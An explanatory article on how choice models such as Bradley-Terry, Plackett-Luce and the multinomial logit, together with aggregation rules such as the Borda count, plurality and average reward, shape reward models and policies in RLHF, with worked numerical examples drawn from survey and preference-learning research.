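# How much the choice of preference aggregation model changes alignment targets

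## Comparison data, choice models and what counts as a collective preference

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one. Voting rules do this in elections, and market researchers do it to forecast which product will sell best. Developers of large language models do it after a model has learned to predict text. They show people two or more of the model's responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a statistical model to these choices. The fitted model assigns each response a number, called its reward, and further training makes the language model more likely to give responses with high rewards. The alignment target is what this training aims at, and it consists of the order of the responses, the size of the reward gaps between them, and the policy that maximizes the reward. A policy is the set of probabilities with which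 the language model gives each possible response.

The people who supply the comparisons disagree with one another, so any procedure that turns their answers into a single reward has to resolve those disagreements. Several statistical models can do this, most of them decades older than language models. Given the same answers, two of these models may produce the same target or quite different ones, depending on what the data contain, how people choose, and how one defines a group's preference.

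### One opinion, three records

If a reader compares three summaries of an article and prefers the short one to the medium one and the medium one to the long one, a researcher can record this as a best choice (short), a full ranking (short, medium, long) or a set of pairs (short over medium, short over long, medium over long). The best choice implies the first two pairs but leaves open how medium compares with long. The ranking implies all three. Surveys also use partial rankings. In an example from *cmrologit*, the entry on ranking data in the manual for the statistics package Stata, 22 personnel managers picked and ranked the best 6 of 20 fictitious job applicants, which places the other 14 below those 6 but doesn't rank them against each other.

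If one consistent person compares every pair of drafts, the answers determine that person's full ranking. Pooled answers from many people may not determine the group's rankings if there is no record of who answered what. For example, if half of a group ranks the drafts short, medium, long and the other half ranks them long, medium, short, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a second group where half the people rank them medium, short, long and the other half rank them long, short, medium. The pooled pairs look the same however many the researcher collects, even though medium is nobody's favorite in the first group and the favorite of half the people in the second. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a general result of this kind from Qin and colleagues, that when annotators are of different types, pairwise answers alone do not identify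 the types and a researcher needs rankings of three or more responses.

### One assumption behind three formulas

Write $u_i$ for the utility of option $i$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that $i$ beats $j$ in a pair:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\sigma(u_i-u_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half where the two utilities are equal. The multinomial logit covers a best choice from a set $S$ of any size:

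$$P(i \text{ from } S)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{u_k}}$$

With two options in $S$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so Bradley-Terry is simply the two-option logit. The Plackett-Luce model builds a full ranking out of such choices: the best option of all, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the options numbered in the order of the ranking,

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{u_k}}$$

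Economists call this the rank-ordered logit and marketing researchers the exploded logit; Stata lists them as names for one model.

All three formulas follow from one model of choice. Each time people judge option $i$, they perceive its utility plus a random error, $X_i=u_i+\varepsilon_i$, and they prefer the option with the highest perceived utility. The error can represent inattention or features of the option that the analyst left out. In this model, the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the two-option logit this way, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Plackett-Luce model of full rankings follows from the same assumption.

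The easiest way to see why is to turn the perceived utilities into a race. Define $T_i=e^{-X_i}$, so that the option with the highest perceived utility has the lowest time. Then

$$P(T_i>t)=P(X_i<-\log t)=\exp(-t\,e^{u_i})$$

which makes $T_i$ an exponential waiting time with rate $e^{u_i}$. Among independent exponential clocks, the chance that a given clock rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That is the multinomial logit, and with two clocks it is Bradley-Terry. Exponential clocks also have no memory: after one has rung, the others are in the same position as at the start, so the race for second place is a fresh logit choice among the options that remain. Multiply the stages and the result is Plackett-Luce.

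Suppose $e^{u}$ is 4 for the short draft, 2 for the medium and 1 for the long. Short then beats medium in two out of three comparisons. When people choose the best of all three, they pick short with probability 4/7 and medium with probability 2/7, the same two-to-one ratio. The ranking short, medium, long has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. So if everyone shares the same utilities and the errors are Gumbel, pairs, best choices and rankings all lead to the same scores given enough data, though rankings need fewer people. With that much data, the choice among the three formulas can change the target only if one of these assumptions fails.

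Adding a constant to every utility changes no probability, so comparisons reveal only differences in utility, not levels. Those differences can be measured only relative to the noise, because a person with modest preferences and small errors gives the same answers as a person with strong preferences and large errors. The size of utility differences relative to noise is called the scale. The distribution of the errors determines the link function, which maps utility differences to probabilities. Normal errors, for instance, give the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

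### Why a mixed population breaks the formula

A single Bradley-Terry model can represent only some patterns of group preference. Ten responses make 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the model has only nine free parameters to match them. Its odds must multiply, so if the odds of A over B are 2 and the odds of B over C are 3, the odds of A over C must be 6. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model reproduces the win rates if and only if each option can be assigned a positive number such that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers.

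A mixture model instead treats the population as several types, each with its own utilities. If type $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of the population, the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_h w_h\,\sigma\!\left(u_i^{(h)}-u_j^{(h)}\right)$$

Each term is a logistic curve, but their average generally is not. Suppose half the people have $e^{u}$ equal to 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent and answer at random. The first half choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 90%. For the whole group, the rates are 62.5%, 62.5% and 70%. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the first two rates would imply a third of 73.5%, so no set of scores fits all three. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) includes a general proposition that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not equivalent to any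 single Bradley-Terry model.

The curve relating utility to choice flattens as the utility gap between two options grows. When a person's gap grows from 0 to 2, their chance of choosing the better option rises from 50% to 88%, but when it grows from 4 to 6, the chance rises by less than two percentage points. Averaged win rates therefore barely reflect the extra strength of strong preferences, and no inverse formula applied to the average can recover it.

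Researchers still routinely fit a single model to such data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As a result, if the win rates do not fit the model, changing which pairs annotators see changes the fitted scores, even with the same annotators and unlimited data.

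### Four standards for a group

To judge whether a model aggregates well, one needs some idea of what the group prefers, and there are several.

The first-choice count, or plurality, scores an option by how many people like it best. The Borda count scores an option by how often it wins against the others. The textbook version in Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter on social choice for machine learning, gives an option one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. When everyone ranks the same options, this amounts to an average win rate. A majority winner is an option that more than half of the people prefer in each head-to-head comparison with an alternative. Average reward is the mean utility that people get from an option, and it is the only one of the four that depends directly on how much people care.

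An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how these can differ. Three equally common types of reader judge the three summaries. One type strongly favors long summaries, one strongly favors short ones, and one slightly prefers the medium length. The win rates below assume that each reader answers with Bradley-Terry noise.

| Draft | Reward to long-lovers | Reward to short-lovers | Reward to the rest | Share of first choices | Average win rate | Average reward |
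|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.498 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.503 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.498 | 1.33 |

First choices are tied. Two of the three types prefer medium to short, and two of the three prefer medium to long, so medium is the majority winner. Medium also has the highest Borda count, by a small margin, but it has the lowest average reward.

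All of the standards are open to dispute. A majority winner may not exist. If a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then every option loses to another by two to one. Unlike a single Bradley-Terry model, a mixture model can represent such a cycle. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* list this ability among the properties of the mixed logit.

Shirali and colleagues argue for average reward on the grounds that comparisons don't determine the level of anyone's utility, so any constant can be added to a person's scores without contradicting the data. These arbitrary constants can change which option is chosen by a rule such as "maximize the utility of the worst-off", but not which is chosen by a weighted sum, and equal weights are the obvious choice. This is a good argument against some rivals, but it doesn't settle how to put different people's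 utilities in the same units. If all types share one link function, as in their model, each person's utility gaps are in effect measured relative to the noise in that person's own answers, so someone who answers erratically has small gaps and little weight in the average.

The average utility also has to be estimated from people's comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward fitted to a mixed population as that of a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's answers. They show that if each person supplies one comparison, then for any method there are populations on which it falls short of the best average utility by a factor that grows with the scale. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a scale of 5, the factor is about 2.5.

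### Two senses of "independence of irrelevant alternatives"

The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) stands for two different conditions, and work on reward models uses both.

In choice models, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. In an example from Stata's *Intro 8*, a commuter is twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus takes a quarter of the trips, IIA implies that driving gets half and walking a quarter, which keeps the ratio at two to one. The logit model has this property because the probabilities share a denominator, which cancels from their ratio. Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 by requiring these odds to be constant, as Rodríguez explains in lecture notes on logit models.

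The logit model handles near-duplicates badly. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people choose "dog" and "cat" equally often, adding "feline" with the same score as "cat" cuts the logit's predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third, although nobody who wanted "dog" has a reason to switch. The paper argues that human preferences over text therefore lack this kind of IIA, while the reward models that developers fit to them have it. A mixture of dog people and cat people, each following a logit, avoids most of the problem because "feline" then takes its share almost entirely from "cat".

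In voting theory, IIA is a condition on the group's ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies it to human feedback, requiring that people's preferences about a third option not affect how the rule ranks the other two. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, any rule that satisfies IIA, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a transitive ranking must let one person's preferences determine the group's ranking.

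The Borda count fails the voting condition, as a numerical example from Shirali and colleagues shows. Two equally common types value response 1 at 6 and 3, and response 2 at 1 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average reward and narrowly wins the direct comparison. When a response 3 that both types value at 2 is added, response 1 beats it 86% of the time and response 2 only 63%, because one type likes response 2 even less than response 3. Response 1 then moves ahead on the Borda count, 0.62 to 0.55 (counting each response as winning half the time against itself). If both types had valued response 3 far below the other two, both would have beaten it nearly every time and response 2 would have stayed ahead.

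A Bradley-Terry model can satisfy Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives but violate Arrow's. Its formula keeps the odds between two options constant whatever else is available. But the fitted order of those two options can flip when people change their minds only about a third, because the model ranks options by Borda count when pairs are sampled evenly.

### From reward to policy

Developers do not usually train a language model to give only its top-scoring response. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations, fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. That version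 is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the KL divergence from it times a weight $\beta$. The policy with the best balance is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It writes the reward in terms of the policy, $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the $Z$ term cancels. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons. The choice model is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

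Because the policy formula contains an exponential, the trained policy depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In a worked case from Rawat, the reference policy gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, their rewards are 1 and −0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The trained policy gives the better action 97%. Halving the reward gap lowers this to 87%, although the order is unchanged. Scaling up all rewards by the same factor has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so a developer can undo it by tuning $\beta$, but tuning cannot undo an uneven change in the gaps. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, so only which response ranks first matters.

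In the example of the three summaries, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the pooled pairs put medium ahead by 0.013, and the trained model writes medium summaries 36% of the time. Training on average reward would reduce this to 2%. With $\beta=0.01$, training on the Bradley-Terry reward would give medium 64%. A single Bradley-Terry model happens to fit these pooled win rates perfectly, so no test of fit would have revealed a problem.

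Modeling choices can enter at three points between people's opinions and a policy like this one. First, the researcher decides which data to keep, for instance only the first choice from each ranking, or all the pairs without the names of those who gave them. Second, the researcher makes assumptions about noise and about how people differ, by choosing a link function and deciding whether everybody shares one set of utilities or each type has its own. Third, the researcher combines people, by counting first choices or wins, averaging rewards, or in some other way. Fitting a mixture leaves this third step undone, since it yields several rewards and training needs one. Fitting a single model to pooled labels combines people by default, through what Rawat calls an implicit aggregation rule, which depends on the sampling scheme and the loss function as well as on the people.

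## One hundred rankings put through five models

Suppose 100 people each rank three responses to the same prompt. Forty of them rank the responses A, B, C. Another 35 rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25 rank them B, C, A. The responses then finish in these places:

| Response | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 35 | 25 | 40 |

The first-choice rule orders the responses A, C, B, because 40 people like A best, 35 like C best and 25 like B best. In head-to-head comparisons, the 60 people who like B or C best prefer both to A, and the 65 who like A or B best prefer B to C. B is therefore the majority winner, and C beats A. The Borda count gives the same order, B, C, A, with average win rates of 62.5%, 47.5% and 40%. This is the exact reverse of the first-choice order, and none of these methods assumes anything about noise or how much people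 care. The order reverses because A has the most first places but also the most last places, which the first-choice rule ignores.

### Scores from first choices, pairs and full rankings

Training requires a reward for each response as well as an order. The multinomial logit, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models all provide these rewards. Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths $e^{u}$ of the three responses, scaled to add up to one.

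The multinomial logit, fitted to the first choices alone, gives strengths of 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.35 for C, which equal their shares of first choices. It would also reproduce any other shares exactly, because three shares that add up to one contain only two independent numbers and the model has two free parameters.

Plackett-Luce uses the full rankings. The probability of the data is

$$\left(a\cdot\frac{b}{b+c}\right)^{40}\left(c\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^{35}\left(b\cdot\frac{c}{a+c}\right)^{25}$$

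Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to each utility to zero gives three equations:

$$40=100a+35\,\frac{a}{a+b}+25\,\frac{a}{a+c}$$

$$100=100b+40\,\frac{b}{b+c}+35\,\frac{b}{a+b}$$

$$60=100c+40\,\frac{c}{b+c}+25\,\frac{c}{a+c}$$

The left side of each equation is the number of times people picked the response for first or second place. The right side is the number the model predicts, given which responses were still available. Strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 solve all three equations exactly, making the right-hand sides 20 + 10 + 10, 50 + 25 + 25, and 30 + 15 + 15. The log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, so this solution is the maximum.

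For Bradley-Terry, the analyst breaks each ranking into its three pairs and treats the 300 results as separate comparisons. The fitted strengths must then reproduce each response's total wins per person:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{a}{a+c}=0.80,\qquad \frac{b}{a+b}+\frac{b}{b+c}=1.25,\qquad \frac{c}{a+c}+\frac{c}{b+c}=0.95$$

The solution is about 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

Both models order the responses B, C, A, but Plackett-Luce puts B further ahead. A first place counts as one choice in Plackett-Luce but as two wins when the ranking is broken into pairs, so second places matter relatively more in Plackett-Luce. This helps B, which wins all 75 of the second-stage choices it takes part in, 40 against C and 35 against A.

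Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, describe these fits as three ways of matching a model to data. The fit to best choices matches how often each option comes first. The pairwise fit, which breaks each ranking into pairs, matches average ranks, here 2.2 for A, 1.75 for B and 2.05 for C. The full fit matches the choices stage by stage. They also prove that if Plackett-Luce is the true model, the pairwise fit has the same parameters as the full one, even though it wrongly treats the pairs from one ranking as independent. This makes the pairwise fit attractive for long rankings. Han and Xu did not use the full fit on data from horse races with up to 14 runners, because its standard errors took too much computation.

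In the example, the two fits differ from each other and from the logit. If the 100 people represent a large population with the same share of each ranking, this disagreement alone shows that Plackett-Luce does not describe that population.

### Three policies

If the reward is the logarithm of the strength and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its strength raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, the Plackett-Luce strengths are raised to the fifth power and become 0.00032, 0.03125 and 0.00243, which gives B a probability of 92%.

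| Model | Data used | Strengths (A / B / C) | Policy (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | First choices | 0.40 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 62% / 6% / 32% |
| Bradley-Terry | Pairs | 0.25 / 0.45 / 0.30 | 4% / 85% / 11% |
| Plackett-Luce | Full rankings | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.30 | 1% / 92% / 7% |

The last two rows differ mostly in scale. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to about 0.154 would bring the Bradley-Terry policy to 2%, 92% and 6%, within a percentage point of the Plackett-Luce policy for every response. A developer who tunes $\beta$ anyway might not notice which of the two models produced the rewards. No positive value of $\beta$ can bring the first row that close, because its responses are in a different order.

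So keeping only first choices changes what the language model writes far more than choosing between Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce does. This holds for these 100 rankings, which I chose to make first choices and pairwise comparisons conflict as sharply as possible.

### Testing first-choice scores on pairs

The logit's scores imply win rates for pairs, which we can check against the full rankings. Under the logit, the odds of A over B stay at 40 to 25 when C is removed. This is the choice-model version of IIA, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents as Luce's Choice Axiom. A should therefore beat B in 40/(40 + 25), or 62%, of comparisons, but it does so in 40% of the rankings.

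The logit's predictions are also wrong about the winner in the other two pairs. It predicts that A beats C 53% of the time and that C beats B 58% of the time, while the true figures are 40% and 35%.

The error appears if C is withdrawn and its 35 supporters have to choose again. Under the axiom, they would split between A and B in the ratio of 40 to 25, with about 21.5 going to A and 13.5 to B, but all 35 prefer B.

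First choices alone are not enough to run this test, because the logit fits them perfectly. The test needs second choices, or a separate question with one response removed. The logit's failure here means that first-choice scores are not a reliable guide to how people would choose between two responses. A could still be the right answer, since forty people like it best and a developer may have reasons to care about that.

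Plackett-Luce fails a similar test in the other direction. It predicts that 50% of people will rank B first, but only 25% do. It also predicts that 36% of people will give one of the three rankings that nobody gave. The model describes everyone with one set of scores plus random error, which is a poor fit for three groups that each have definite preferences.

### A mixture without a winner

The natural fix is a mixture of three types, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, each with its own Plackett-Luce utilities. Such a mixture can match the rankings arbitrarily closely, but it doesn't determine which response is best for the group.

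If the first type has utilities of $2g$, $g$ and 0 for A, B and C, a member of this type produces the ranking A, B, C with probability 49% when $g=1$, 91% when $g=3$ and 99% when $g=5$. Every member did produce that ranking, so a larger $g$ always fits better and no value is best. Fang and colleagues describe the same effect in a single Bradley-Terry model, where the estimated utility of an option that beats every opponent goes to infinity. Utilities of $10g$, $g$ and 0 also approach a perfect fit as $g$ grows, so we cannot tell from the rankings which pattern is right.

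The rankings don't determine the number of types either. Two types fit as well as three. In the two-type version, 40% firmly rank A, B, C, and 60% put A far below the others and choose C over B with odds of 35 to 25. The 60% are nearly indifferent between B and C, whereas the three-type version has two opposed camps. Fang and colleagues report a theorem that when people rank all $n$ options, a Plackett-Luce mixture with $(n+1)/2$ or more types is not identifiable. For three options, that means two or more types.

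To average the types' rewards, someone therefore has to assume how strongly each type cares. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the average rewards are

$$A:\ 0.80,\qquad B:\ 1.25,\qquad C:\ 0.95$$

and B comes first. If the first group instead values A at 10, and nothing else changes, A's average rises to 4.00 and A wins easily. With $\beta=0.2$, the first assumption produces a policy that gives B 75%, and the second produces one that gives A more than 99.9%.

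The winner changes well before the value reaches 10. A overtakes B once the first group values A at more than 3.125, on a scale where that group values B at 1 and C at 0. If the second group cares more instead, C takes the lead once that group values it at about 2.9. Any of the three responses can therefore have the highest average reward without anyone changing their ranking.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that comparisons alone cannot settle such questions in general. The proof uses two populations in which everyone values one response at 0. In the first, half the people value a second response at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, the values are 1 and −3, for an average of −1. The proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more, so both populations split 50–50. Any fixed method of learning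 from comparisons therefore gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. If people instead make mistakes, and make fewer when the gap in value is larger, their answers contain some information about how strong their preferences are, provided that the analyst knows how the mistakes arise.

### Why Bradley-Terry follows the Borda count

The average rewards under evenly spaced utilities, 0.80, 1.25 and 0.95, equal the win totals in the Bradley-Terry equations. With values of 2, 1 and 0, a person's utility for a response is the number of responses they rank below it, and the average of that number is the Borda count before dividing by the number of opponents. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry puts options in Borda order whenever people compare all pairs equally often and the fit can give each option any score. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar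 earlier results.

The proof needs only the first-order condition. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$, and $r_i$ the fitted score of $i$. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big]$$

The derivative of one pair's term with respect to $r_i$ is $p_{ij}-\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, the true win rate minus the fitted one. At the maximum these differences add up to zero for each option, so that

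$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

Now add one half to both sides. Since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, the sum on the left can then include $i$ itself:

$$G(r_i)=\tfrac12+\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij},\qquad\text{where}\quad G(t)=\sum_{j}\sigma(t-r_j)$$

$G$ is the same function for every option and always increases with $t$, so one option scores higher than another exactly when its win total is higher, which proves the theorem. The proof also works if the analyst adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ to keep scores finite, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, because the penalty only adds $\lambda t$ to $G(t)$.

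The proof depends on both conditions. If people compare some pairs more often than others, the terms have different weights for different options and there is no common $G$, so the order can differ from the Borda order. If the scores come from a neural network, responses share parameters, and training may not be able to satisfy the condition for each response separately. The theorem is therefore only an approximation for a real reward model, although it is exact for a table of scores.

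The Borda order can differ from the majority's preference. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second option is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first option beats each of the others 60% to 40% and has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 and 2. But Bradley-Terry ranks the second option first, because beating the third 90% of the time raises its Borda score to 0.60, above the first option's 0.57 (counting each option's comparison with itself as half a win).

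Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda score ignores how strongly people prefer an option. An option's score is the share of options that a person values less than it, averaged over people, with ties counting half. Only each person's ranking matters, so an option that someone loves counts no more than one that they slightly prefer to the rest. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the minority of information that it badly needs. Using average utility would reverse this result, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous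 too.

### What the pairs leave out

A scoring rule gives an option a fixed number of points for each place in someone's ranking. With three options, the first-choice rule gives 1, 0 and 0 points, and the Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and its rescaled versions are the only scoring rules whose ordering of the options can be worked out from pairwise shares.

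A second group of 100 people shows that the first-choice rule cannot be computed from pairwise counts alone. Suppose 5 of them rank the responses A, B, C; 35 rank them B, A, C; 35 rank them C, A, B; and 25 rank them B, C, A. As in the first group, 60 prefer B to A, 60 prefer C to A, and 65 prefer B to C, so Bradley-Terry gives the same scores. But A is now the favorite of 5 people instead of 40, and B is the favorite of 60 instead of 25, so the first-choice rule now picks B, as Bradley-Terry does.

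Bradley-Terry discards even more. When every pair is compared a fixed number of times, the fit depends only on each option's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues list this property as one possible foundation of the model. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that Bradley-Terry follows from requiring win totals to carry all the information about the scores. For the 100 rankings, those totals are 80, 125 and 95, and any other results with the same totals would give the same rewards.

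### The closest Bradley-Terry model

The order of the scores follows from the Borda theorem. The size of the gaps follows from the result of Pukdee and colleagues that the fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, and the proof is short. The average loss for a pair with true win rate $p$ and fitted win rate $q$ is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. This equals the entropy of $p$, which no choice of scores can change, plus the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. If $m_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve the pair $i,j$, the whole loss is

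$$\text{loss}(r)=\text{constant}+\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

Each pair in the example has a weight of one third, and the weighted divergence is 0.005. When used to predict the same pairs, the Plackett-Luce strengths have a divergence of 0.010 and the first-choice strengths have one of 0.080.

The closest model still misses every pair:

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
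|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| C over A | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| B over C | 65.0% | 60.1% |

The fitted model's predictions are all off by 4.9 percentage points, and the errors form a cycle. A beats B more often than predicted, B beats C more often, and C beats A more often. Each response's extra wins in one comparison cancel its shortfall in the other, so its total wins match the prediction and further fitting would not change the scores.

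Pukdee and colleagues tested this effect in a simulation. They took win rates that followed a Bradley-Terry model and added cyclical deviations that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. They then trained small neural networks on data from both versions. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without the cycles and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points without the cycles, but only to 6.6 points with them. With the cycles, more data brought the networks closer to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, but those scores still didn't describe the preferences accurately.

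A Bradley-Terry model fits the win rates exactly only if the odds multiply. Hamilton and colleagues give an easy way to check this for any three options. The product of the win rates around a cycle must be the same in both directions. For A over B, B over C and C over A, the product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.156, but in the other direction it is 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.084, so the fit cannot be exact. An exact fit would also require B and C to have equal scores, because they beat A equally often, yet B beats C 65% of the time.

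With only 100 people, an analyst could easily miss this. A standard likelihood-ratio test on the three win rates, treating the answers as independent, gives a statistic of 3.0, below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84.

Pukdee and colleagues also translate the condition into a statement about how the data arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The odds of $i$ over $j$ are then

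$$\frac{p_+(i)\,p_-(j)}{p_+(j)\,p_-(i)}$$

which is a ratio of one number for $i$ to one number for $j$. Bradley-Terry is therefore exact, and the score of a response is $\log\big(p_+/p_-\big)$. Conversely, any win rates that fit a Bradley-Terry model could have come from data of this kind. Developers who build comparisons from separate generators of good and bad responses can make the condition true by design. Pukdee and colleagues give the opposite case as a warning sign: if someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model.

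## Survey rankings: using first choices only or the full order

Economists and market researchers have often compared first choices with full rankings from the same respondents. They usually want to know how much people value a product's features, so they write an option's utility as a weighted sum, $u_i=\theta\cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the option's features, such as price and size, and the coefficients $\theta$ are the weights to be estimated.

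The rank-ordered logit, as economists call Plackett-Luce, applies the same coefficients to the choice at every rank. If the model is right, estimates from first choices and from full rankings should agree, though full rankings are more precise. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated people who ranked five options exactly as the model assumes. Full rankings from 100 people gave estimates about as precise as first choices from 300.

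### Coefficients that shrink with depth

With real respondents, the two sets of estimates often disagree. The marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting rank ordered choice set data within the stochastic utility model*, were the first to report this. Their test fits separate coefficients $\theta_m$ to the choices at each rank $m$ and compares the log-likelihood $\ell$ with that of a fit in which all ranks share the same coefficients:

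$$LR=2\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(\hat\theta_m)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m(\hat\theta)\right]$$

If the coefficients are equal, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $(M-1)K$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of coefficients. Chapman and Staelin noted that including lower ranks adds observations, which reduces sampling error, but that people seem to assign those ranks more randomly. They proposed using only the first few ranks and choosing how many with tests of this kind.

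Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found a more regular pattern in a survey where people ranked eight options for a mobile telephone. As they added lower ranks, the coefficients moved closer to zero. They too suggested relying on the top few ranks, but they also proposed a model that keeps every rank and lets the amount of noise change:

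$$\theta_m=\sigma_m\theta,\qquad \sigma_1=1$$

If $\sigma_2$ is 0.7, people's second choices reflect the same preferences as their first choices, but the utility differences are 70% as large relative to the noise.

This model allows only uniform shrinkage, where every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion and the trade-offs between features stay the same. In *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst* (Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues, 2017), Polish students ranked holidays. The coefficients were 0.52 for a hotel instead of a campsite and −2.19 for each extra 1,000 zloty in price, so the hotel was worth about 237 zloty more than the campsite (0.52/2.19 × 1,000). If both coefficients shrank by 17%, this value would still be 237 zloty. If only the hotel coefficient shrank by 17%, it would drop to 197 zloty, and a hotel costing 220 zloty more than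 a campsite would no longer be worth the extra money.

A developer could undo uniform shrinkage in a reward model by tuning the penalty weight $\beta$, but unequal shrinkage can change the order of the responses.

### Coherent respondents and the wrong noise

The usual explanation for the shrinkage is that people rank carelessly once they get past the options they like. Ordering several options is tedious, and few people have thought much about which of two unappealing products they dislike less. In Yan and Yoo's alternative explanation, everyone ranks consistently but the analyst has assumed the wrong distribution for the errors.

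The example has three options, with utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each person's errors come from a uniform distribution with the same variance as the Gumbel distribution that the logit model assumes. A person draws one error per option, adds it to the option's utility, and reports the resulting order without mistakes. Out of every 96 people, 64 rank option 1 first, 25 option 2 and 7 option 3.

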